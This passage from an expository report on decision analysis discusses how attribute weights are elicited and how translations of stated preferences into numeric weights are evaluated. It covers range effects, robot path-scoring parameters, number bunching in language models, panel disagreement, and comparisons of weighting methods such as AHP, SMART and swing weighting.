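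Rating the options first does not seem to solve the problem. Lin (2013), in *An investigation of the range sensitivity of attribute weight*, tested a version of the analytic hierarchy process, a popular method in which people compare attributes two at a time. Participants evaluated the options before the attributes, which could have drawn their attention to the ranges. The resulting weights and weights that people stated directly as ratios were both still significantly less sensitive to range than swing or trade-off weights.

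*Range and Number-of-Levels Effects in Derived and Stated Measures of Attribute Importance* reports more encouraging evidence. In its experiments, all five measures of importance, including people's own ratings, responded to the range. This shows that direct ratings can adjust to the range, but not that they adjust enough.

Monat also counts six experiments by Jane Beattie and Jonathan Baron as evidence of poor adjustment, because the range made no difference in five of them. Baron's own account suggests the opposite. People in those experiments rated whole options, and the researchers inferred rates of exchange, such as dollars per hour, from the ratings. A rate of exchange is the first factor in the range rule, kᵢ/kⱼ, and it ought to stay the same when the list of options changes, whereas a weight on a 0-to-1 scale ought to change with the range. Anyone comparing results on range effects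 has to check whether the researchers measured rates of exchange or weights.

### Scales that do not depend on the list

Monat's remedy keeps people's importance weights and changes the scales. The ends of a *global scale* are a level the speaker would call excellent and one they would call terrible, based on their own experience or imagination rather than the options on offer. Suppose the flat-hunter calls a rent of 700 euros excellent and 1,300 terrible, and calls no commute excellent and a 90-minute commute terrible. At 8 euros a minute, the commute scale covers 720 euros of value and the rent scale 600. The commute weight is 0.55 with or without flat D, which agrees with what the flat-hunter said.

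In Monat's first experiment, 42 students and staff at an American university considered three cars priced at 22,900, 23,000 and 23,100 dollars. The most expensive car was clearly better in every other respect. The middle one beat the cheapest by one mile per gallon and one point for style. With global scales and importance weights, the most expensive car scored highest and the cheapest lowest for every participant. With swing weights and scales fitted to the three cars, the cheapest scored above the middle one for six participants. An experiment with televisions gave a similar result, while one with electric guitars showed almost no difference. About two-thirds of the participants in the car experiment preferred to give importance weights rather than swing weights.

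These experiments favour global scales by design. Monat chose options with nearly equal prices, where swing weights are most likely to fail, and decided in advance which ranking was right. But a buyer who would rather have 100 dollars than one mile per gallon and one style point has not made a mistake. Still, some evidence suggests that the participants had misjudged the range. Those whose two rankings disagreed had a median swing weight of 0.33 on price, compared with 0.11 for the rest, although the prices differed by only 200 dollars.

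The main drawback is that someone has to find out where each scale ends. Participants' idea of a terrible price for a family car ranged from 22,000 to 60,000 dollars. If the flat-hunter's terrible rent were 1,500 euros instead of 1,300, the commute weight would fall from 0.55 to 0.47 and rent would have the larger weight again. A translator working from one sentence would have to guess these endpoints. The endpoints also go out of date. Monat mentions a colleague who thought 15 cents was an excellent price for a gallon of petrol in 1973 and thought the same of 1.25 dollars by 2009.

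The method also relies on people having those same ends in mind when they say how important something is. Monat calls this a hypothesis that still needs testing. Von Nitzsch and Weber's results don't support it, since weights that referred to an intuitive range were no better than the others. Monat objects, however, that they never asked people for their extremes.

An evaluator can use fixed scales without making that assumption by choosing and publishing the ends of each scale, then asking for swings or trade-offs between those ends. Several groups of decision analysts have combined wide scales with swing weights in this way. Monat worries that this adjusts for the range twice, which happens only if the swings refer to the listed options while the ratings refer to the wider scale. If both use the same ends, the range rule holds.

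### What 0.5 means to a robot

Unlike rents and commutes, the parameters that control a robot often have no units, so people need an *anchor*, a situation that a given number stands for. Defining 0.5 as "medium", as Sethuraman and colleagues did, is not enough, because the effect of a weight also depends on the size of the quantity it multiplies.

Imagine a robot with two possible paths. The direct one is 3 metres long and passes 0.5 metres from a person. The detour is 4 metres long and passes at 1.5 metres. The robot scores each path as

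score = p × distance from the person − e × length of the path

where p is the weight on keeping away from people and e the weight on efficiency. The detour adds 1 metre to both quantities, so it wins whenever p is larger than e. With p at 0.6 and e at 0.5, the robot takes the detour.

Now suppose an engineer divides the distance from the person by 5 metres, the reach of the robot's sensor, so that this term runs from 0 to 1. The detour then adds only 0.2, so the robot takes it only if p is more than five times e. With e at 0.5, no value of p up to 1 is enough. The robot goes straight past the person, although its weights and the instruction behind them have not changed. Nobody can judge whether 0.6 is the right translation of "keep away from people" without knowing which version of the formula the robot uses.

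Different weights can also produce the same behaviour. In the first version, there are only two paths, and the robot takes the detour whenever p is above e. With e = 0.5, it takes the detour whether p is 0.6 or 1, but a test that treated 0.6 as correct would give 1 an error of 0.4. Similarly, if the shortest path were always the fastest, moving weight between efficiency and speed would not change the behaviour.

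Doubling both weights never changes the choice either, because it doubles the score of every path. A translator that answers 1 and 0.5 where the label is 0.5 and 0.25 has therefore described the same behavior. If the weights don't have to add up to 1, as in Sethuraman and colleagues' system, the evaluator should consider rescaling the translator's weights and the label's to a common total before comparing them. But rescaling is a mistake if the formula contains another term that stays fixed, such as a reward of 10 for reaching the goal, because doubling the other weights would then make that reward count for less relative to them.

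Anchors that describe behaviour avoid much of this trouble. For example, 0 could mean that the robot avoids collisions but otherwise ignores people, 0.5 that it passes them at 1.2 metres in an open room, and 1 that it passes them at 2 metres. A speaker or a reader could then say which behaviour they want without knowing the formula. When told to keep its distance, Sethuraman and colleagues' robot stayed much further from people in the kitchen than in the office, so the anchor has to specify the room.

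### Why language models favour certain numbers

A language model may return 0.7 because the statement supports that number or because the model often produces it. In *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs*, Licht, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) studied this tendency by asking five open-weight models to score texts from 1 to 9. The models scored survey answers about immigration for fear, campaign advertisements for negativity, and statements in US congressional hearings for grandstanding. The researchers compared these scores with scales built from many human judgements about which of two texts was more extreme.

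The models' answers bunched on a few values, which differed from model to model. Llama 3.3 70B gave most of the advertisements either a 1 or an 8. Licht and colleagues compared pairs of models using a common measure of agreement, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. The results ranged from 0.08 for fear of immigration to 0.90 for the advertisements. Finer scales don't prevent bunching, since models asked for a number from 0 to 100 tend to give multiples of 5 or 10. One likely reason is that people write round numbers more often. In one large collection of training text, "25 percent" appears about five million times and "24 percent" or "26 percent" about one million.

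One remedy is to average a model's answers, weighted by the probability it assigns to each, instead of using only the most likely one. If it gives 0.7 a probability of 60% and 0.8 a probability of 40%, the average is 0.74. Averaging usually improved the scores, but it hardly helped Llama 3.3 70B, which assigned so much probability to its first choice that its averages still clustered near 0, 0.9 and 1 on a rescaled range.

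Bunching distorts the sizes of the numbers much more than their order. Without examples in the prompt, Llama 3.3 70B ranked the advertisements almost as well as Qwen 2.5 72B, with rank correlations of 0.89 and 0.91 against the human scale. But Llama's typical error was more than twice as large, 0.29 compared with 0.13. An evaluator who needs weights would therefore prefer Qwen, though a test that checks only order would barely distinguish the two models.

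Giving the models five scored examples helped considerably in many cases. Choosing the examples to illustrate particular points on the scale did not consistently work better than picking them at random. So although anchors make a label meaningful to people, they may not correct a model's bias towards certain numbers.

Scoring a text for negativity differs from weighting someone's priorities, and newer models may behave differently. Still, the weights estimated by Yuan and colleagues' route planners clustered in a similar way. Human decision makers do something similar. Pöyhönen found that their weights depended on which numbers a method suggested to them, and concluded that the numbers often conveyed only a ranking. Asking humans for the labels therefore doesn't guarantee that the difference between 0.6 and 0.7 means anything.

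The range rule lets an evaluator test this without a true weight. The evaluator gives a translator the flat-hunter's sentence twice, once with flats A to C and once with D added. If every minute counts the same, adding D should double the ratio w/(1 − w), whatever the speaker's trade-off. A translator that gives 0.7 for the first list should give 0.82 for the second. If it gives 0.7 both times, its weights imply that a minute is worth 23.33 euros to the speaker in the first case and 11.67 in the second. The prompt should make clear that the speaker had seen neither list, because someone who says that the commute matters more while looking at a 90-minute journey may mean something else by it. A translator can pass with the wrong price per minute if that price is the same for both lists.

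### What to state before writing a label

The table below lists what an evaluation should specify before anyone decides on a correct weight. The second column uses the original three flats as an example, and the third uses an invented robot.

| What to state | Flats | Robot |
|---|---|---|
| Both ends of every scale, in units | Rent 800 to 1,200 euros, commute 10 to 50 minutes | Passing distance 0.5 to 2 metres, path 3 to 6 metres |
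| Whether the ends move with the options | Yes, so new flats require new weights | No |
| How levels in between rate | Straight line | Straight line up to 1.5 metres, little gain beyond |
| The whole formula, including any fixed terms | Weighted sum, weights add up to 1 | Weighted sum plus 10 for arriving |
| What the speaker had in view | No list yet | The robot moving through an office |
| Which numbers the translator may return | Any from 0 to 1 | Tenths, with described anchors at 0, 0.5 and 1 |

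The formula belongs on the list because some preferences do not fit a weighted sum. Morton (2017), in *Multiattribute value elicitation*, gives the example of a house-buyer who would enjoy extra space in a cheap house because they would have money left over for parties. In an expensive house, the same space would only be more to clean. The value of the extra space depends on the price, so no single weight for space is correct, however carefully the evaluator fixes the range.

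Where the attributes have units, the evaluator can write the label as a rate of exchange, such as 8 euros a minute, and calculate the weights for each list from that. The label then stays correct when flat D is added, but it may not be correct in a much more expensive city. Baron asked 53 people what they would pay to shorten a shopping trip from 90 minutes to 30. Their answers averaged about 16 dollars an hour when the purchase was a 90-dollar CD player and 29 dollars an hour when it was a 270-dollar television. People seem to judge a sum of money partly as a proportion of the price. A label of 8 euros a minute should therefore also record that it refers to rents of around 1,000 euros.

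## When readers of the same statement disagree

After an evaluator has fixed the ranges and the formula, someone still has to supply the weights. Experimenters who would rather not make them up can ask a panel of readers.

When a panel of readers assigns the weights, one person's habit of writing 0.7 for "matters more" no longer determines the label, and the spread of the answers gives some idea of how wide a range of weights fits the statement. But the readers have no more information than the translator has.

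### An average that nobody holds

Suppose Ines, Jonas and Petra read that a short commute matters more to the flat-hunter than rent. When they consider flats A, B and C, they weight the commute at 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9 respectively. Evaluators usually average such answers, which would make the label 0.6.

| Source of the weight | Weight on commute | Implied price of a minute | Flat chosen | Error against the label |
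|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | 0.4 | 6.67 euros | A | 0.2 |
| Jonas | 0.5 | 10 euros | C | 0.1 |
| Petra | 0.9 | 90 euros | B | 0.3 |
| Average | 0.6 | 15 euros | B | 0 |

A translator that returns the average, 0.6, gets a perfect score even though none of the three readers gave that weight, and one that exactly matches any reader's weight loses marks. The average also selects flat B, the worst of the three flats for the flat-hunter, although Ines's and Jonas's weights both rank C above B.

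The average even depends on the units. If the readers had stated a price per minute, their average would have been 35.56 euros, which corresponds to a weight of 0.78. The median, or middle answer, avoids this problem because its value as a weight, 0.5, and its value as a price, 10 euros, represent the same trade-off. With an odd number of readers, the median is also one reader's actual answer. With three or more attributes, however, the full set of median weights may not match any reader's answer, because the medians for rent, commute and size may come from different readers, and they may not add up to 1.

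Averaging more readers' answers cancels out individual quirks but not shared mistakes, such as taking "matters more" to guarantee the larger number. If a hundred readers disagreed as much as these three, chance would rarely move their average by more than about 0.05. But if the average stayed at 0.6, it would still be 0.16 above the flat-hunter's true weight of 0.44.

### Four ways to arrive at 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9

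How an evaluator should handle the three answers depends on why they differ. The simplest explanation is carelessness. Petra may have skimmed the sentence, noticed the word "commute" and typed a large number. Careless readers tend to contradict themselves, so an evaluator can catch them by including the same statement twice, or by reversing it and checking that the weight falls. Clearer instructions and comprehension questions should reduce the problem.

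How people read is a less reliable guide. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) describes a study that tracked annotators' mouse movements as they compared two replies to a prompt. They tended to skip the ends of the replies, but reading less was not associated with more disagreement. Re-reading was associated with agreement, and long, looping paths through the text with disagreement. An annotator who loops may be struggling with an unclear text, so looping alone is a bad reason to discard an answer.

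Careful readers can also disagree because the statement is ambiguous. "A short commute" might mean as short as possible or just short enough, say under half an hour. If Petra understood it the second way, only flat B qualifies, and a weight of 0.9 makes sense because it ensures that B is chosen. Because the ambiguity is in the statement, the same readers may agree about other statements. Many readers will also be unsure of their own answer, which an evaluator can check by asking each for the lowest and highest weight they would accept. More context from the speaker would help. Telling readers to treat "short" as under 30 minutes would also make their answers more similar, but the experimenters would then be deciding part of the label.

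In *Judgment Sieve*, Chen and Zhang (2023) tested separate remedies for individual uncertainty and for disagreement between people. Participants rated how similar pairs of words were and how toxic online comments were, using a tool that measured both kinds of uncertainty. Adding context to the most ambiguous tenth of each set reduced individual uncertainty by 21.4% for the word pairs and 25.7% for the comments. For the most disputed tenth, other participants discussed the items and drew up guidelines, which reduced disagreement by 22.2% for the word pairs and 11.2% for the comments.

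Giving everyone more context about every item slightly increased disagreement, by 2.06% for word pairs and 3.54% for comments. This may be because the context made people surer of different answers. In a simulation, matching the remedy to the problem reduced both kinds of uncertainty among the items that received a remedy, but the improvement was not significant across all items.

Readers who understand the statement in the same way may still assume different ranges. If the evaluator had not shown the three readers any flats, they could all believe that the flat-hunter would pay 10 euros more in rent for each minute saved on the commute, and still give different weights. Ines might picture rents that differ by 600 euros and commutes that differ by 40 minutes, and give the commute 0.4. Jonas might picture differences of 400 euros and 40 minutes, and give it 0.5. Petra might picture differences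 of only 100 euros but 90 minutes, and give it 0.9.

An evaluator can detect this by asking readers what ranges they had in mind and converting each weight into a price per minute. If the prices match, the readers disagreed only about the ranges. Better instructions can help more with this kind of disagreement than with any other, because the evaluator only has to show readers the list. But people adjust too little to ranges even when they see them, so it is safer to ask for the price per minute as well.

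The speaker also does not say how much more the commute matters, and readers may fill that gap with their own values. If Petra hates commuting, she will give commutes a high weight for many different speakers, and her answers will resemble the weights she would choose for herself. *From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025) describes a similar habit in research by Jiang and de Marneffe on whether one sentence implies another. Some annotators accepted small, plausible additions as implied, while others rejected anything the text did not state.

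Readers can disagree a lot because their own priorities differ. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven readers compared 60 pairs of texts written by language models and agreed on which they preferred barely more often than chance. Their written reasons suggest that they noticed the same features but ranked them differently, with some putting a clear narrative ahead of emotional immediacy. Those differences were legitimate because the readers were giving their own preferences, but a panel judging what someone else wants should set its own priorities aside. Telling panelists to answer for the speaker may help, but they will still lack a numeric weight if the speaker never gave one.

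If several readers weight the same statements, and see some of them twice, an evaluator can separate these causes with a simple model:

wᵢᵣₖ = mᵢ + aᵣ + dᵢᵣ + eᵢᵣₖ

Here wᵢᵣₖ is the commute weight that reader r gives statement i on occasion k. The average answer for the statement is mᵢ, and aᵣ is how far the reader tends to go above or below the others on every statement. The term dᵢᵣ is specific to this reader's interpretation of this statement, and eᵢᵣₖ is what changes when the same reader answers again. Large values of e suggest carelessness or indecision, while large values of d on a few statements suggest that those statements are ambiguous. A large a means the reader has a consistent habit across statements. Asking for the reader's own weights and the ranges they assumed helps show whether that habit comes from their values or from the flats they imagine. We can't separate d from e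 unless readers answer the same statement more than once.

### Four people read the same requests

Jovine and colleagues tested LISTEN on four tasks: choosing a flight from Chicago to New York for a student, a flight from Ithaca to Reston, Virginia, for a professor, headphones for a college student, and a timetable for university exams. The speaker who wrote each request had also ranked a shortlist by hand, so the researchers could compare their four readers with the speaker.

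Besides the version of LISTEN that uses weights, Jovine and colleagues tested one that runs a tournament. In each of 24 rounds, the language model picked the best of 32 randomly drawn options, and it then chose among the winners. The readers ranked their top 20 options, but the researchers scored only each reader's first choice.

The score is the speaker's rank for the chosen option divided by the number of options, so lower is better. An option that is not on the shortlist gets the average of the remaining ranks, which is (m + 1 + N)/2 for a shortlist of m out of N options. In the Reston task, the professor ranked 12 of 216 flights. Choosing the professor's favourite scores 0.005, choosing the twelfth scores 0.056, and choosing any unranked flight scores 0.53. A reader who chooses the flight the professor would have put thirteenth therefore gets the same score as one who chooses the worst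 flight, so the score mostly reflects whether the choice was on the shortlist.

Some of the readers' first choices were very close to the speaker's own, but many missed the shortlist. Jovine and colleagues take this contrast as a sign that people associate many different preferences with the same request.

The requests leave room for interpretation. The student flying from Chicago set a limit of 400 dollars per ticket for a round trip, but the list contained only outbound flights, so a reader could apply the limit to the one flight or leave some of it for the return. The student also "highly preferred" direct flights without saying how much more they would pay for one. In one version of the headphones request, the writer said they would rather have a rating of 4.8 from 20,000 reviews than 4.9 from 1,000. Unlike "highly preferred", a stated trade-off like this rules out some weights.

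LISTEN chose shortlisted options more consistently than the readers did, but this is weak evidence that it understood the requests better. Each version ran 40 times with each of two language models, and 40 runs of one model are more like one reader answering 40 times than like 40 readers. The researchers also removed the request from the prompt. With Llama 3.3 70B, the tournament did better on all four tasks when it had the request, but with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the results with and without it mostly overlapped. Like a reader, a model can evidently find options that a speaker likes by relying on common ideas of a good flight or good headphones.

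Some mismatches may come from the weights rather than from how anyone interprets the statement. Jovine and colleagues introduced *concordance* to measure how well linear weights suit a task. They drew 10,000 random sets of weights, with each weight between −1 and 1, and counted how often the highest-scoring option was on the speaker's shortlist.

| Task | Options | On the shortlist | Share on the shortlist | Concordance |
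|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam timetables | 4,938 | 11 | 0.002 | 0.0015 |
| Chicago to New York | 903 | 16 | 0.018 | 0.0025 |
| Headphones | 77 | 15 | 0.195 | 0.055 |
| Ithaca to Reston | 216 | 12 | 0.056 | 0.336 |

Jovine and colleagues interpret low concordance as a sign of complex preferences that linear weights cannot easily represent. The exam request fits that description, since it sets out tiers of goals and uses the lower tiers only to break ties. But in three of the four tasks, random weights did worse than picking an option at random would have (the share in the fourth column). One likely reason is that half of the random weights have the wrong sign. The exam request lists eleven measures, all better when lower, and a random draw gets all eleven signs right only once in 2,048 tries. Low concordance therefore does not prove that sensible weights would fail.

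Concordance still has some predictive value. LISTEN's weights did especially well where it was high. When the researchers replaced the headphones request with one that had no strict requirements, concordance rose from 0.055 to 0.244 and the weights version improved significantly, while the tournament did about as well as before. The two requests also differed in other ways. One asked for the cheaper of two equally good pairs, and the other said price did not matter.

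The study had one speaker per task and four readers, so it cannot show how much of the scatter comes from the wording. A speaker's ranking may not match their own request, and another person who wrote the same words might have ranked the options differently. Comparing the readers' full lists of 20 would help. If the readers mostly agreed with each other but not with the speaker, the speaker probably left something out. Jovine and colleagues suggest that a future system could return a set of options covering the different preferences a request might express.

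### Asking for every answer a reader would accept

The readers of those requests may have disagreed less than their first choices suggest, because some may have thought several options equally good. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) study what happens when an evaluation doesn't record this. They look at language models used as judges, which rate other models' output for qualities such as toxicity or relevance. Developers usually check such a judge by comparing its ratings with people's. Each person can be asked for a *forced choice*, which is a single rating, or a *response set*, which is every rating they consider reasonable.

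Suppose an evaluator asks a panel whether the commute or rent should get the larger weight, given the flat-hunter's sentence. The table shows two imaginary panels in which readers who would accept either answer toss a coin when they have to choose.

| | Accept only commute | Accept only rent | Accept either | Forced to choose: commute | Forced to choose: rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel 1 | 40% | 30% | 30% | 55% | 45% |
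| Panel 2 | 10% | 0% | 90% | 55% | 45% |

Most readers in panel 1 hold firm, conflicting opinions, while nearly everyone in panel 2 thinks the sentence leaves the matter open. The two panels' forced choices are identical, but a translator that gives rent the larger weight contradicts 40% of panel 1 and only 10% of panel 2.

Guerdan and colleagues express the general case as

O = F E θ*

where θ* contains the shares of people who would settle on each response set after careful thought. The matrix E describes their errors, such as overlooking an answer they would have accepted. The matrix F describes how people with each response set choose when they have to give one answer, and O contains the resulting forced choices. In the table, E changes nothing and F is the coin toss. Leaving errors aside, Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices reveal the response sets only if the question is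 "fully specified", with a separate option for every combination of acceptable answers. Adding "either could be larger" would do that here.

The researchers compared ways of selecting a judge on 11 rating tasks with nine commercial language models. They checked how closely the selected judge matched people when filtering unwanted output or estimating how common a quality was. Judges selected by standard validation with forced choices performed as much as 31% worse than those selected by comparing response sets.

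That figure is the worst case, and it rests partly on simulation. The datasets contained only people's forced choices, so Guerdan and colleagues assumed a range of probabilities that someone who had picked one answer would also have accepted the other. They based the range on the models' behavior. In a task about the fluency of summaries, for example, estimates for different models ran from 0.1 to 0.53. The experiments show how badly forced choices can mislead, but they do not measure how often real people would accept several answers.

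The remedy requires fairly little data. When the researchers simulated having both kinds of answer for only 100 items and used these to estimate F, they selected judges almost as good as those selected with complete response sets. If an evaluator has only forced choices, Guerdan and colleagues recommend comparing the judge's whole distribution of answers with people's, instead of just the most common answer.

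Their method works only for separate options, whereas a weight can be any number from 0 to 1. An evaluator could still use it by dividing the scale at the points where the decision changes. In the flat-hunter's case, this gives one range of weights for each flat. Ines might accept the weights that select A or C, Jonas only those that select C, and Petra those that select B or C. When they had to choose only one, each flat got one vote, but all three readers would accept C.

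The model also assumes the same F for everyone who rates an item. That assumption fails if Petra always picks the highest commute weight she can justify and Ines always picks the lowest. An evaluator would then do better to collect response sets from the whole panel than to estimate them from a few.

### Experts and the values in an interview

Experts can disagree even when they have hours of material to work from. In *Can LLMs Capture Expert Uncertainty?*, Kostina, Dikaiakos and colleagues (2026) had six specialists, including anthropologists and economists, read transcripts of 12 two-hour interviews with people in China about their hopes, anxieties and families. The experts identified the values each person expressed, using psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of ten broad types of human values, such as security and achievement. A majority vote decided the top three values for each interview.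 Agreement between the experts was 0.389 by Krippendorff's alpha, a measure on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

The researchers then compared each expert with the combined judgement of the other five, to see what score a person could expect. The experts matched 58% of the top three, or about 1.7 values out of three. Picking three of the ten values at random would match 0.9 on average. Qwen3, the best of the four open-weight language models in the study, matched 57%. It was worse at ordering the values, scoring 37 to the experts' 52 on a measure that gives most credit for the top of the ranking. The ordering result is more worrying for anyone who wants weights, because a correct set of three values doesn't show which should count most.

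Qwen3's choices matched the panel's about as well as another expert's would have, at least on which values to include. This doesn't show that the panel was right about the interviewees, because the labels came only from the experts. The sample is also small, and scores varied widely between interviews.

All four models' answers included security much more often than the experts' did. Combining three models by majority vote raised agreement with the experts by about 9.5 percentage points over the average single model, but voting cannot remove a bias that all the models share. Kostina and colleagues suggest that the models might have picked up something the experts missed, but only the interviewees could have said whether that was so.

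A model's own uncertainty could not replace the panel's. The researchers changed the prompt and measured how much each model's answers varied for each value. The models were not reliably unsure about the same values as the experts, with a correlation of 0.46 for Qwen3 and lower for the others. Llama 3.3 70B's answers also varied much less than the experts' did, with a typical standard deviation of 0.15 compared with 0.25, so an evaluator who saw only Llama's answers would underestimate how open the interviews were to interpretation.

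### When to average and when to keep the answers apart

People who build annotated datasets have traditionally treated disagreement as noise, assuming that each item had one correct label and combining the answers to find it. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) recounts how researchers came to question this. Aroyo and Welty argued that disagreement often reflects real ambiguity. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski studied judgements about whether one sentence implies another, and found that disagreement persisted as they collected more ratings. Researchers who call their approach perspectivist now want to preserve annotators' separate opinions, and some competitions score models on how well they predict the whole spread of answers.

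Averaging is reasonable when readers are estimating the same thing and their errors are independent. If Ines, Jonas and Petra had given 0.46, 0.5 and 0.54, the average would be close to what each of them meant, and all three weights would select flat C. Their actual answers, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9, select three different flats. An evaluator should keep these answers separate, at least until it is clear whether the readers interpreted the sentence differently.

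The perspectivist argument applies only partly to stated values. Much of it concerns questions such as whether a comment is offensive, where the people answering may be among those it would offend, so their opinions count in their own right. Petra has no such stake in the flat-hunter's commute. Her answer of 0.9 is worth keeping if she gave it because "short" can mean under half an hour, since that is a possible meaning of the statement. If she gave it because she hates trains, it shows only that the statement was vague enough for her to apply her own preference.

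An evaluator who keeps every answer also keeps the careless ones, so the evaluator has to screen the readers first. A fair screen tests whether readers contradict themselves, not whether they differ from the rest. Ines gave the commute the smaller weight, 0.4, after reading that it mattered more, which looks like a mistake. Yet her answer is the closest of the three to the flat-hunter's true weight of 0.44. Removing her would raise the panel's average to 0.7, which the experimenters might have chosen without asking anyone.

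## Asking people for their weights directly

Only the flat-hunter could have told an evaluator that Ines came closest. An evaluator could instead ask the speaker for weights at the start and use those as the label. This seems simpler, but the weights people give depend a good deal on how the analyst asks.

### One trade-off, several answers

In direct rating, the simplest method, people give each attribute whatever number seems right, and the analyst divides each number by the total. In point allocation, they divide 100 points among the attributes. In SMART, the simple multiattribute rating technique, they rank the attributes by how important it is to improve each one from its worst level to its best, then give the lowest-ranked attribute 10 points and more important ones more points. In the analytic hierarchy process (AHP), they compare attributes in pairs on a scale from 1 to 9, where 1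 means equally important, 3 slightly more important, 5 strongly, 7 very strongly and 9 extremely. In pricing out, they say how much money an improvement in an attribute is worth to them.

To price out the commute, the analyst asks how much extra rent the flat-hunter would pay to cut the journey from 50 minutes to 10. The flat-hunter says 320 euros, which gives the true weight of 0.44 when compared with the 400-euro range of rents.

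The AHP cannot produce that weight. With these ranges, rent is worth 1.25 times as much as the commute, but the standard scale has only whole numbers. An answer of 1 gives the commute a weight of 0.50, and an answer of 2 gives it 0.33. If the flat-hunter says rent is slightly more important, the commute gets 0.25, which implies a minute is worth only 3.33 euros. Some analysts instead use a "balanced" scale with the values 1, 1.22, 1.5 and so on up to 9.

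The other methods allow any number, but people like round ones. The table shows what happens if the flat-hunter keeps the same trade-off throughout and rounds each answer.

| Method | Exact answer | Rounded answer | Weight on commute | Flat chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point allocation | Commute 44, rent 56 | 40 and 60 | 0.40 | A |
| SMART | Commute 10, rent 12.5 | 10 and 10, or 10 and 20 | 0.50 or 0.33 | C or A |
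| Swing weighting | Rent 100, commute 80 | 100 and 80 | 0.44 | C |
| AHP, whole numbers | Rent 1.25 times the commute | 1 or 2 | 0.50 or 0.33 | C or A |
| AHP, balanced scale | Rent 1.25 times the commute | 1.22 | 0.45 | C |
| Pricing out | 320 euros | 300 euros | 0.43 | A and C tie |

An evaluator who used these answers as labels would have weights from 0.33 to 0.50 for one person who never changed their mind.

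### When the same people used several methods

Borcherding, Eppel and von Winterfeldt (1991), in *Comparison of Weighting Judgments in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, had 200 people weight the attributes of possible nuclear waste sites in the United States. The study compared four methods: a ratio method much like SMART, swing weighting, the trade-off method and pricing out. No method did best on every test.

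Borcherding and colleagues checked whether people's rankings agreed with their numbers within each method, and agreement was weakest for the trade-off method. The weights from pricing out did not correlate with those from any other method, according to a summary by Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1997) in *On the convergence of multiattribute weighting methods*. But they were the closest to weights the researchers had obtained from managers at the US Department of Energy. The ratio and swing methods did badly enough on this comparison for the researchers to doubt their usefulness.

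Neither kind of agreement shows which weights were right. In both the ratio and swing methods, people put numbers on improvements, so the two methods may agree because they share faults. The managers were not the participants, so a participant who disagreed with them may have had different priorities. Comparing the flat-hunter's weights with a letting agent's would raise the same problem.

In Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen's own experiment, conducted over the internet, 407 people, most of them students, each named three jobs they might take and two to five attributes that mattered to them. They then weighted the attributes by direct rating, SMART, the AHP, swing weighting and the trade-off method, in random order. All five methods produced the same complete ranking for 56% of people and the same top job for 69%. For the other 31%, the choice of method could decide which job an evaluation treated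 as best.

The weights differed more than the rankings did. The table shows the average ratio between the weights of a person's two most important attributes. Each range covers the averages of up to four groups, which used different versions of the AHP. The last column, calculated from the ratios, shows the weight the more important attribute would get if those two were the only attributes.

| Method | Ratio of first weight to second | First weight if there were two attributes |
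|---|---|---|
| Swing weighting | 1.23 to 1.45 | 0.55 to 0.59 |
| Direct rating | 1.31 to 1.62 | 0.57 to 0.62 |
| Trade-off method | 1.36 to 1.56 | 0.58 to 0.61 |
| SMART | 1.46 to 1.83 | 0.59 to 0.65 |
| AHP, balanced scale | 2.17 to 2.44 | 0.68 to 0.71 |
| AHP, whole numbers | 3.76 to 3.93 | 0.79 to 0.80 |

A translator that returned 0.8 would look excellent against labels from the standard AHP and poor against labels from swing weighting.

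Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen trace the differences to the numbers each method leads people to use. In swing weighting, 62% of participants used only multiples of ten, as did 44% in SMART. The AHP gave the clearest evidence, because the researchers could change the numbers behind the words. "Strongly more important" made up 22% of the answers when it stood for 5 and 18% when it stood for 2.33. People seem to have chosen the words and paid little attention to the numbers. If so, the analyst who designed the scale decided how large the weights would be.

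The researchers also calculated weights from each person's ranking alone, using a formula that gives the attribute in place i out of n

wᵢ = (1/n)(1/i + 1/(i + 1) + … + 1/n)

With two attributes, the formula always gives weights of 0.75 and 0.25. Its weights selected the same job as direct rating, SMART, swing weighting and the trade-off method each did for 76% to 78% of people, which is impressive for a formula that uses no information about size. For the flat-hunter, though, it would never choose C. It would choose A if they ranked the attributes by their actual ranges, and B if they ranked them by their own sentence.

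Asking people how much more important one attribute is than another can still help. *Attribute weighting methods and decision quality in the presence of response error* simulated judgements with random error and found that ratio judgements led to decisions at least as good as rankings did. However, several known errors in weighting do not cancel out over many answers the way random errors tend to.

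Checking for contradictions does not reliably identify good answers either. Of the 373 people who used the trade-off method in the internet experiment, 36 were perfectly consistent, and all of them answered as if every attribute were equally important. Another 35 gave at least one answer that made an attribute worthless, such as treating the best salary as no better than the worst. A consistency check would have kept those 36 people, whose answers may have taken the least thought.

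### Weights that drift towards equality

People tend to give attributes weights that are too similar, which researchers call *equalizing bias*. *Equalizing bias in eliciting attribute weights in multiattribute decision-making* (Rezaei, Arab and Mehregan, 2021) tested five weighting methods with 146 university students, who weighted attributes for choosing a form of public transport. The bias was weaker with the AHP and the best-worst method than with SMART, swing weighting and point allocation. In the best-worst method, people compare every attribute with both the most and the least important one. Grouping related attributes and weighting the groups reduced the bias in all five methods.

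An earlier study, *An Experimental Comparison of Different Approaches to Determining Weights* (Schoemaker and Waid, 1982), is consistent with this. It found that the weights people gave directly were closer to one another than those from the AHP, trade-offs or a statistical analysis of people's overall judgements, though the methods ranked the options similarly.

A wider spread of weights is not necessarily more accurate. The standard AHP scale offers few ratios between one and two, so it may separate weights that should be close. The best evidence comes from tasks where the experimenters know the correct weights. Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen cite one such experiment, by Schoner and Wedley, in which the AHP was less accurate than a procedure similar to SMART. Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in the Tradeoff Procedure Within Multi-Attribute Value Theory*, describe another, in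 which SMART and swing weighting both gave too much weight to the less important attributes. So weights do drift towards equality, but a method can also spread them too far apart.

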